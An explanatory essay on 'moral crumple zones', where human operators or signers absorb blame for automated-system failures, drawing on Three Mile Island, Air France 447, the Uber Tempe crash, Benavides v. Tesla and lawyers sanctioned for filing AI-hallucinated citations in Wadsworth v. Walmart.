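# Moral crumple zones and nominal human sign-off on AI-produced work

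## What a moral crumple zone is and what a signature is supposed to do

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what the system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term for people who operate or supervise machines, such as control-room staff, airline pilots and the backup drivers of experimental cars. The term is now also relevant to office work, where AI systems draft legal briefs, replies to patients, scan reports, insurance claim denials and engineering reports, and a qualified person often still has to sign the result.

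A sign-off is a person's formal statement, by signature, seal or click, that they stand behind a piece of work. It is nominal when the signer lacks the time, information, skill or authority to check the work. If the work is wrong and somebody is hurt, the signer is easier to identify than the company that makes or sells the AI system (the developer) or the firm, hospital or insurer that uses it and sets the signer's working conditions (the deployer).

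### Elish's definition and its limits

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how responsibility for an action can end up with "a human actor who had limited control" over an automated system. The metaphor comes from cars, whose crumple zones fold in a collision and absorb force that would otherwise reach the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator protects the technology, because after an accident people think the operator failed and still regard the technology as sound.

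Elish writes that a moral crumple zone can arise by accident or by intention. Control over a complex system is spread among designers, managers, software and operators, while responsibility tends to stay with the operator nearest to the failure. Her main cases are the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), an earlier history of autopilots, she and Tim Hwang found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as automation replaced human action. Her smaller examples include Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers would have to "sign off" by clicking on a turn signal before a self-driving car changed lanes.

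The operator protects other people as well as the machine. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point to those who designed, programmed, manufactured, bought or deployed the system, some of whom may have been better placed to prevent the accident. They also distinguish the moral crumple zone from a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs legal and moral liability regardless of who benefits. In their usage, even someone with real authority can be a moral crumple zone if the blame shields somebody else. Elish's definition is narrower because it requires limited control. The difference matters for doctors and lawyers, who usually have the formal authority to say no.

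Elish limits her claim to how the public, mainly in America, perceives blame, and leaves theories of legal liability aside. She does think that these perceptions affect formal proceedings through press coverage and official accident reports, and that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. But a court can disregard press coverage, so whether the law puts the loss on the operator has to be established case by case.

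Elish also says that not every automated system produces the effect. The Therac-25 was a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault, and that the technician could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. She concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a sudden and widely reported accident. It also seems to matter whether the operator looked able to step in. A handful of famous accidents cannot show how common the effect is, and Elish calls the concept a provocation. Still, the comparison with the Therac-25 is a bad sign for people who sign off on AI-produced work, because a signature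 is a written record that somebody had the chance to step in.

### Scapegoats, responsibility gaps and deserved blame

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" is narrower than "scapegoat". It describes cases where the way a system divides work between person and machine puts the operator in line for blame before anything has gone wrong. The operator may still be at fault. Elish says the staff at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse, but she objects to accounts that mention only their errors and leave out the managers, designers and regulators.

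A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody seems fairly answerable. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the phrase in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that people cannot fully predict or control a learning machine, so society must give up either such machines or the idea that some person is responsible for what they do. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the problem is older and wider. Companies and bureaucracies produced gaps in blame long before machine learning, a problem known as "the problem of many hands". In their example of an automated car, the driver, the carmaker, two software suppliers, a standards agency and a licensing agency all influence how the car behaves, and it may crash in a way that none of them could have predicted or prevented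 alone.

A moral crumple zone puts too much blame on somebody, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody can fairly be blamed. A gap can lead to unfair blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher's warning that people who cannot find a proper target for blame may start to want a scapegoat. A moral crumple zone can also form without a gap, when a manager or developer was plainly at fault but the operator drew the attention. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that when responsibility is lost in a government office that uses AI, the cause is design decisions about the technology and the institution, and that nothing about AI makes the loss inevitable. If they are right, the people who made those decisions can be held responsible for them.

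Some signers do deserve the blame they get. Philosophers usually set two conditions for this, control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats each as necessary and the two together as sufficient. On the standard account in the encyclopedia's entry *Moral Responsibility*, control means that the person could have done otherwise. Knowledge may include awareness of what they are doing, what makes it wrong, what may follow and what the alternatives are.

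Ignorance does not always excuse people from blame. In the encyclopedia's example, John, who works at a fitness centre, presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John had thrown away the booklet that explained the button without reading it, that would be what the philosopher Holly Smith calls a "benighting act", an act or omission that causes one's own later ignorance. Most philosophers think that people who are to blame for their ignorance are not fully excused by it. A professional who signs a document without reading it is like the John who threw away the booklet if they had a free afternoon to read it, but not if their employer allows ninety seconds per document, unless taking the job on those terms was itself the benighting act.

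Philosophers disagree about how far back such blame can reach. Michael Zimmerman argues that John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he knew then that it was wrong, or if his ignorance resulted from an earlier act he knew was wrong. On this view, a signer who drifted into approving everything without thinking about it might escape all blame. Critics answer that people could then avoid blame simply by not thinking. They hold that a person can be blamed if they had the relevant knowledge but weren't thinking of it, like a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food.

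### What a sign-off can do

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human can play in an automated decision, and urge lawmakers to specify which ones they want. The most important purposes of a signature are to catch errors, give the client someone to hold accountable, motivate the signer to be careful, and satisfy a rule.

Human review can catch errors, though often fewer than one would hope. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. It accused people and began to take their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement, and a later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Of the accusations that a human had reviewed, 44 percent were still wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so comparing the two rates does not reliably show how much review helped. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*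 (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. How much power and access an overseer needs depends on the task.

Holding someone to account means the client can ask a named person for reasons and, if the reasons are bad, seek compensation or a penalty. Crootof and colleagues think this can be legitimate where the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The prospect of a penalty also gives the signer a motive to check the work more carefully, but this helps only where a closer check would reveal something, and it motivates only the signer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that people who can escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm. This applies to the manager who sets the quota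 if blame regularly stops at the signer.

A person can also sign off because a rule requires it. Crootof and colleagues call this a "stand-in" role, in which the human serves as proof that something has been done about the risks of automation, whether or not it has. They suspect that many people who supervise automated decisions now play this role.

A sign-off can satisfy a rule and do nothing else. Suppose a city requires a licensed arborist to sign every safety report on its street trees. The contractor buys an AI system that writes them from photographs, and gives one arborist 240 reports a day, or two minutes each. She sees the text but not the photographs, she can't send a report back, and the contractor dismisses anyone who falls behind. She can't catch errors however carefully she reads, because a report on a rotten tree reads just like a report on a healthy one. She doesn't know why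 a tree passed, so she can't explain it to the city, and she couldn't pay for a serious injury. The city clerk checks that each report is signed and files it. When a branch falls on a cyclist, the newspaper prints the arborist's name.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a similar reviewer, who approves three hundred proposals a day from an AI system that services loans. In an eight-hour day, that allows just over a minute and a half for each. When the system wrongly freezes customers' accounts, the book argues that the reviewer's approvals are evidence of a badly designed check, and that the organisation remains accountable under European and Indian data protection law. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the most serious failures of human oversight: people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do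 it, while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

### Who pays, and why people miss errors

Blame is a judgment about a person. Legal liability settles who has to pay, and three kinds of it come up again and again.

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by taking less care than a reasonable person, or a reasonable member of their profession, would. American courts sometimes express this test as a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden B was smaller than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L (B < P × L). If a $50 check would eliminate a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 loss, then P × L is $100, and skipping the check is negligent.

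The lawyer Nanda Min Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, shows that the formula fits some signers badly. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects patterns that no human eye can see, the burden of checking its output by eye is close to infinite, so under the formula a clinician who doesn't check it is not negligent. Htin argues that in practice courts may still find the clinician negligent, because they may reason backwards from the harm and assume that somebody must have skipped a precaution.

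Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It gives the injured person a defendant with more money. The employee is normally still liable too and can still lose a professional licence, and the rule often does not cover independent contractors. It also applies only if the employee did something wrong, so if the signer took all the care that the conditions allowed, the injured person has to show that the employer was negligent in setting those conditions.

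Product liability makes the maker of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, in many cases without proof that the maker was careless. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, argues that current negligence and product liability rules, together with contract terms that limit liability, nonetheless shield the makers of AI products from responsibility for harm. It proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to the humans outside it.

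Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire emergency. Although the robot had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit, past a clearly marked safe route. Reviewing a draft is calmer than fleeing a fire, so the result does not carry over directly. But people also become worse at spotting anomalies when they monitor passively, an effect psychologists call vigilance decrement. A signer with the necessary skill and documents may therefore still miss an error, as many competent colleagues would. Htin concludes that a regulator who demands a check that people cannot reliably perform is in effect demanding a breach of duty.

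### Three questions for any case

These distinctions come down to three questions about any signer whose name is on work that went wrong:

- Could the signer have found the error with the time, information and skill they had?
- Could they have refused to sign?
- Did they bear more of the loss than their share of control?

The question about finding the error covers both what the signer knew and what they should have known. A fair standard is what a competent colleague would have found in the same position with the same amount of time. That standard should allow for fatigue, but it should not excuse a signer who had an hour to check the work and used none of it.

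One way to test whether signers have control is to ask whether they can refuse. Nearly all of them can on paper, so the test also has to consider what would happen to them if they refused and whether refusing would have changed anything. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, warn against "pseudo-choices", options that exist only to make oversight look real, and found that people left with a single option felt less responsible for a crash. However, the philosopher Carolina Sartorio argues that people who know they could not have done otherwise can still be to blame, as long as this knowledge played no part in their decision. The fact that an employer would have forced a signer to approve a document is therefore little excuse if the signer would happily have approved it anyway.

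Loss covers damages, fines, dismissal, suspension of a licence, a criminal record and public disgrace. We can assess each party's share of control by listing what it could have changed, though we can't state that share as a percentage. In the arborist's case, the contractor could have cut the quota or shown her the photographs, and the developer could have made the system flag doubtful trees. Comparing loss with control separates a moral crumple zone from a nominal sign-off. If the contractor pays the cyclist and defends the arborist in public, her signature was still worthless as a check, but she has not absorbed anyone else's blame.

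A signer can also owe an explanation of what happened, whether or not they were at fault. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends this "strict moral answerability" for people who direct AI agents, on the grounds that they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The arborist had little such opportunity, while the contractor that bought the system and set the quota had considerably more. On this account, the cyclist should ask the contractor for an explanation first.

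## The accidents behind the idea: a reactor, an airliner and two cars

Elish based the idea of a moral crumple zone on accidents in which the people at the controls had a chance to step in and some of them made matters worse. Their mistakes make these accidents a harder test of the idea than cases with blameless operators.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor core, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Elish traces the fault to maintenance workers who were trying to clear a clogged pipe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* leaves open whether the cause was mechanical or electrical. Backup water should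 have flowed in, but according to Elish, workers had accidentally left valves in its pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

Pressure then rose in the loop of water that cools the core, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, letting cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open it was off. The light didn't show whether the valve had moved.

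The operators also had no gauge for the depth of water over the core. The designers had seen no need for one, because the vessel around the core was always full in normal operation. The operators judged the level from the pressurizer, a separate tank that controls the pressure in the loop. Its gauge read high, so they concluded that the core was under water. Emergency pumps were adding water to the loop, but the operators cut the flow back because they feared that the pressurizer would fill. At one stage, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, 700 gallons a minute were leaving through the stuck valve and more than 100 through another line, while only 50 were coming in. The main coolant pumps later began to vibrate, and the operators switched them off. The core overheated, and more than a third of it melted. The plant released little radioactivity, and the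 NRC reports no detectable health effects.

The operators had some clues to what was wrong. The tank that collected the escaping coolant filled up, and its own relief valve opened about 15 minutes into the accident. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the operators fixated on the pressurizer and discounted such signs. If they had left the emergency pumps running, the accident would have been minor. But they would have had to disbelieve several instruments at once, with alarms ringing, to infer what a single water gauge could have shown them.

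Early public accounts focused mostly on the operators. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The Associated Press reported that operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end of its article. Elish notes that the coverage relied on press releases from the plant's management, the state governor's office and the NRC. The management had run the plant and the NRC had regulated it, so both had reasons to prefer an account that blamed the night-shift operators.

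The presidential commission that investigated the accident described systemic problems and called for better design of operators' equipment. It also wrote that the equipment was good enough that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish argues that people usually take "human failures" to mean the operators' failures, although managers and designers are also human. The clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to use a shortcut when testing valves, to save time and money. The NRC's account now lists equipment malfunctions, design problems and worker errors together.

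Elish's evidence for a moral crumple zone in this case consists of headlines, official reports and a later television documentary. She doesn't report that any operator was fined or prosecuted. The case therefore supports her claim about public perception but isn't evidence that the law punished the operators.

### Air France Flight 447

On an Airbus A330, computers sit between the pilots' controls and the moving parts of the wings and tail. A plane stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep for them to produce enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In the usual mode, "normal law", the computers override any input that would make the plane stall. When the computers lack reliable data, they switch to "alternate law", and the pilots lose that protection.

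Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The French air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed its last minutes from the flight recorders in the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The times below are in UTC:

- **2:10:05.** Ice crystals have probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnects and the controls switch to alternate law. The copilot in the right-hand seat takes over and pulls the nose up.
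- **2:10:51.** The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The copilot keeps pulling the nose up, and the plane climbs to about 38,000 feet.
- **2:11:42.** The captain, who had left the cockpit ten minutes earlier, comes back. Within seconds the stall warning stops, after 54 seconds. The angle of attack is now above 40 degrees and the plane is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
- **About 2:12:17.** The copilot pushes the nose down. The angle of attack decreases and the stall warning starts again.
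- **2:14:28.** The plane hits the sea.

The stall warning stopped because it depended on angle-of-attack readings, which the computers rejected as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The warning was therefore silent when the stall was at its worst, and it returned when a pilot did the right thing. The design of the controls added to the confusion because, as Elish points out, neither pilot could feel through his own stick what the other was doing, and at one stage one was pushing forward while the other pulled back.

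Still, the crew had usable information. The warning had sounded for almost a minute before it stopped, and the false speed on the left-hand display lasted only 29 seconds. Elish herself writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. All three had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. She attributes their failure partly to their experience, because the two copilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots mostly monitor the systems, and research shows that awareness and manual skill decline under automation. The copilot at the controls had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft.

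The BEA summed up the accident as a succession of six events, starting with the inconsistent airspeeds and followed by five things the crew did wrong or failed to do. The BEA does not apportion blame, and it made 41 recommendations on topics including training and cockpit design. American news outlets nevertheless led with the pilots. CNN's story quoted the BEA's phrase "total loss of cognitive control" and mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew the probes could ice up. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, modifications to the aircraft had begun two days before the crash, and the European regulator had decided not to make new probes mandatory. Elish contrasts this coverage with a 1986 newspaper article about an earlier Airbus, in which an expert promised that the plane's computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

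The French courts took 17 years to reach a different view. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but a higher court sent it to trial in 2021. In 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies, finding some imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). On 21 May 2026 the appeal court reversed the acquittal, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

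In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Cour d'appel de Paris identifies what people outside the cockpit could have changed. Airbus could have programmed the cockpit display to explain the origin of the fault in the first seconds, which the court thought would have let the crew react properly. It could also have introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident, and the experts said the plane was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. Airbus had classed the probe failure as "major", when a "hazardous" rating would have allowed the regulator to ground the aircraft, and it had been slow to warn airlines. Air France had trained its crews poorly for this failure and had made too little use of reports from crews who had experienced it in 2008 and 2009. After examining the file, the court rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash.

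Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". But the published list of faults describes each company's negligence as an indirect but certain contribution to the situation that made the deaths possible. That wording allows for the pilots' errors to have contributed too. The president of the victims' association, whose son died in the crash, said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the pilots, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

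Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court. Airbus (2026) stressed that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal. If the conviction stands, Flight 447 will be a case in which the press made the pilots a moral crumple zone and a court later shifted the blame. The correction came too late to help the pilots, who died in the crash, and the fine equals a few minutes of either company's revenue.

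### The pilot-in-command rule and autopilot certification

A decades-old US federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of an aircraft and the final authority over it. Elish reports that courts have consistently upheld this rule when assigning liability. The rule has stayed the same even though computers have since taken over most of the flying.

Such a rule makes sense because somebody has to decide at once in an emergency, and a crew that had to consult the manufacturer would lose time. The regulation also gives the pilot real power, including permission to break other flight rules when an emergency demands it. Automation leaves that authority unchanged but affects the pilot's ability to use it well. The American rule did not govern Flight 447, which was a French flight, but the accident shows how awkward a rule of this kind can be. The captain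 was out of the cockpit for the first minute and a half of the emergency, on a long flight that carried an extra copilot so that pilots could take breaks.

The way regulators certify autopilots adds to the problem. Under the American guidance Elish cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Regulators certify the software and assume that a competent pilot will be ready when it disconnects, but human factors research suggests that people handle such sudden handovers badly. The certification does not cover accidents that arise from the handover itself, so once investigators establish that the autopilot disconnected when it should have, the pilot is the only part of the system left that could have malfunctioned.

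This is Elish's best explanation of how a moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it. But the guidance she cites covers small aeroplanes, and regulators certify large ones such as the A330 under separate rules, so her account of Flight 447 is an argument by analogy. The French appeal court's findings support the analogy, because most of the faults it found concern what the crew knew, saw or had practised when the computers handed over control.

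### The Therac-25, where the maker took the blame

The operator of the Therac-25 radiation machine also made an input error. If an operator quickly typed an incorrect series of commands, the software could release radiation while the screen showed an error that implied no dose had been given. The operator would then try again, and the patient would receive several doses. The New York Times headline included the words "Computer Mistake".

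Besides the late publicity and the technician's lack of warning, Elish points to a difference in the kind of failure. The Therac-25 did not do what its designers intended, whereas the accidents at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 happened even though the systems responded to a mechanical failure largely as planned. Investigators can point to a software bug, but a badly designed control room or a confusing handover is harder to describe as a defect, and the operator's mistake is plainly recorded.

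With only one counterexample, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most. The delay, the technician's lack of information and the plain software error all made the technician harder to blame. Accountability in the Therac-25 case was still poor. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who used the same accidents to show how having many programmers and executives involved obscured each one's responsibility. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write that people discounted the incidents because they were overconfident in the machine's design and because operators and regulators assessed the risks poorly. The company was eventually blamed, but patients were harmed in the meantime.

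### Tempe, 2018: a guilty plea for the driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

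The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash, so any emergency response depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down about six seconds before the impact. She looked up about one second before it and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

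The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Cameras in the car recorded the operators, but the company rarely checked the footage. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB also criticised Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

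Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The company therefore had, or could have built, a safeguard that did not rely on anyone staying alert.

The order of the NTSB's findings matters, because "probable cause" sounds more important than "contributing factor". The NTSB does not assign fault, and the law bars its reports from civil suits for damages, but the public hears the cause first. By then, much of the public had already heard an opinion about who was to blame. Elish quotes Tempe's police chief, who said within about a week of the crash that Uber was probably not at fault and that she might seek charges against the backup driver.

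Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case announced that she saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

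Tempe comes closest of these cases to a moral crumple zone in law as well as in public opinion, although its operator is also the hardest to excuse. She could have seen Herzberg, and she had the authority and the means to brake. But she had no say over the number of operators in the car, the disabling of its automatic emergency braking, or its software.

### Benavides v. Tesla: a divided verdict

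A civil jury, unlike a prosecutor, can divide responsibility by percentage. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

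Tesla argued that McGee's negligence caused the crash, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. In Florida each defendant generally pays only its own percentage, so Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's bill to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial.

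The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 a coalition of business groups asked that court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would extend product liability law by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment reversed. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

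Both drivers were looking at or for a phone while a machine steered, yet the legal results were almost opposite. The Tempe operator faced a criminal case, which Maricopa County brought after the Yavapai County Attorney had found no basis for charging Uber. Angulo and Benavides' estate brought a civil case against Tesla. They had every reason to pursue the defendant that could pay, and the jury could hold both Tesla and McGee responsible. The different results therefore don't show that the Tempe operator was more to blame than McGee. Criminal courts can also hold companies responsible, as the French appeal court did when it convicted companies of manslaughter, so much depends on whether anybody brings the company's decisions before a court.

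### If the operator really did make a mistake

One objection is that several of these people deserved blame. The reactor staff throttled the emergency water. The copilot of Flight 447 held the nose up while a stall alarm sounded, and other crews had survived the same sensor failure in earlier months. The Tempe operator was watching television at work, and McGee took his eyes off the road at 62 mph. The term "moral crumple zone" is unnecessary if it is just a sympathetic name for a person who caused an accident.

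One reply, from Kroll and colleagues, is that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, and that investigators should generally assume operators act in good faith and make the best judgments they can with the information they have. That assumption is reasonable for the reactor staff and mostly for the pilots, but not for the operator who streamed a show when her whole job was to watch the road.

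The Tempe operator made a mistake, but it was a predictable one. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning the inattention that sets in when a machine usually performs well. A company can plan for typical mistakes when it designs a job. Uber could have kept the second operator, watched the camera footage or left Volvo's automatic braking on, and each of these steps would have protected the public whichever operator was in the car. Punishing one operator may make others more careful for a while, but it doesn't change the conditions that made her inattention likely.

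The Tempe operator can be fully to blame for watching her phone, and Uber can also be fully to blame for relying on one unsupervised person to stay alert for hours, because blame does not have to add up to a fixed total. Elish's idea is useful because it directs attention to Uber's share, which people tend to overlook once they have blamed the operator. It also explains why they overlook it. The operator's mistake is recent, visible and easy to describe, while Uber decided to remove a colleague from the car months earlier, in an office.

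McGee's case shows the limits of the idea, though. Elish's definition requires limited control, and he had a brake, a steering wheel and a clear duty to watch the road. Assigning him two-thirds of the blame seems fair, even if Tesla's design made his inattention more likely. But if the Eleventh Circuit reverses the verdict outright, he will legally bear all the blame for the crash, including the third that the jury assigned to Tesla.

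## Lawyers who signed briefs they had not checked

The operator in Tempe had a few seconds to notice Elaine Herzberg, whereas a lawyer who signs a court filing usually has hours or days to check it, and a legal database for looking up every case it cites. Yet since 2023 American judges have repeatedly received briefs that rely on court decisions that don't exist, because a lawyer asked an AI system for supporting cases and nobody looked them up. Judges call these invented decisions hallucinations, and they have punished both the lawyers who wrote the briefs and colleagues who only signed them.

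### Wadsworth v. Walmart

One of the best-documented examples is *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc.* (2025), a product liability suit over a fire, heard in federal district court in Wyoming. On 22 January 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers filed motions in limine, which ask a judge to keep certain evidence from the jury. The motions cited nine cases, eight of which didn't exist.

The motions carried three lawyers' electronic signatures. Rudwin Ayala, of the national firm Morgan & Morgan, wrote the motions. His supervisor, T. Michael Morgan, had suggested excluding one term but otherwise took no part. Taly Goody, who had her own firm, was local counsel, a locally licensed lawyer who signs alongside lawyers from out of town. Neither Morgan nor Goody appears to have received a copy before Ayala filed the motions.

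Ayala had uploaded his draft to MX2.law, apparently Morgan & Morgan's own AI platform, and typed requests such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine". He also asked for a paragraph arguing that the jury shouldn't hear that a discarded cigarette had started the fire, with federal cases from Wyoming to support it. The cases it supplied were fake, and he left them in without checking. He told the court that he had never used AI in this way before. His other filings in the lawsuit appeared to cite real cases, some with database reference numbers, so he evidently had the means to check.

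The defendants raised the possibility of AI use on 29 January. The plaintiffs' lawyers seem not to have discovered their mistake until 6 February, when the judge, Kelly Rankin, ordered them to explain why he should not sanction them. They withdrew the motions the next day, admitted what had happened and paid the defendants' lawyers for the work of responding. Their clients in effect lost the chance to make those motions.

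Ayala accepted that he had been wrong to rely on the platform. LawNext reports that Morgan and Goody had relied on Ayala's reputation and experience and argued that they weren't responsible for motions they hadn't drafted. They did not claim that he had used their signatures without permission. Rankin held that their failure to review the motions made no difference to whether they had broken the rule. He added that even someone who knew nothing about the use of AI could have spotted warning signs. The fake citations had no page references and gave only the year, where a citation copied from a legal database would show the full date.

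The judge fined Ayala $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case, and he fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each. He did not sanction the law firm Morgan & Morgan. The firm had trained its staff not to use the software as Ayala had, and after the incident it added a notice telling users to verify the output themselves.

### What a signature certifies under Rule 11

All three lawyers had broken Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers papers filed in civil cases in federal trial courts. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, traces the requirement that lawyers sign such papers to English courts in the time of Sir Thomas More. The requirement was then meant to make litigants hire a lawyer and to keep documents in proper form. The idea that a lawyer who signs also vouches for the merits of a claim seems to have emerged only in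 the 1800s.

Under the present rule, at least one lawyer must sign every paper. A lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies four things about it, to the best of their knowledge and after an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances:

- It has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law.
- Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.
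- Its denials of the other side's facts are justified.

An invented case is not existing law, so citing one breaches the second condition. In 1991 the Supreme Court added that a signature certifies that the signer has read the document. A lawyer who signs a document without reading it therefore makes a false statement about their own conduct, even if the document is sound. Much the same is true of an engineer's seal.

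Judges generally ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so an honest belief that the brief was sound is no defence. They are supposed to judge the lawyer's conduct as of the moment of signing, without hindsight, and to impose no heavier a sanction than is needed to deter a repetition. These limits give lawyers some protection against the backwards reasoning that Htin fears in negligence cases.

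Appeals courts differ on when a judge may sanction a lawyer under Rule 11 without a request from the opponent. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the faulty paper. The lawyer has no such grace period when the judge raises the matter, so some appeals courts, including the Second Circuit in New York, allow sanctions in that situation only if the lawyer acted in bad faith. Others apply the ordinary test of reasonableness. A careless but honest lawyer may therefore be fined in Kansas but not in New York for the same mistake.

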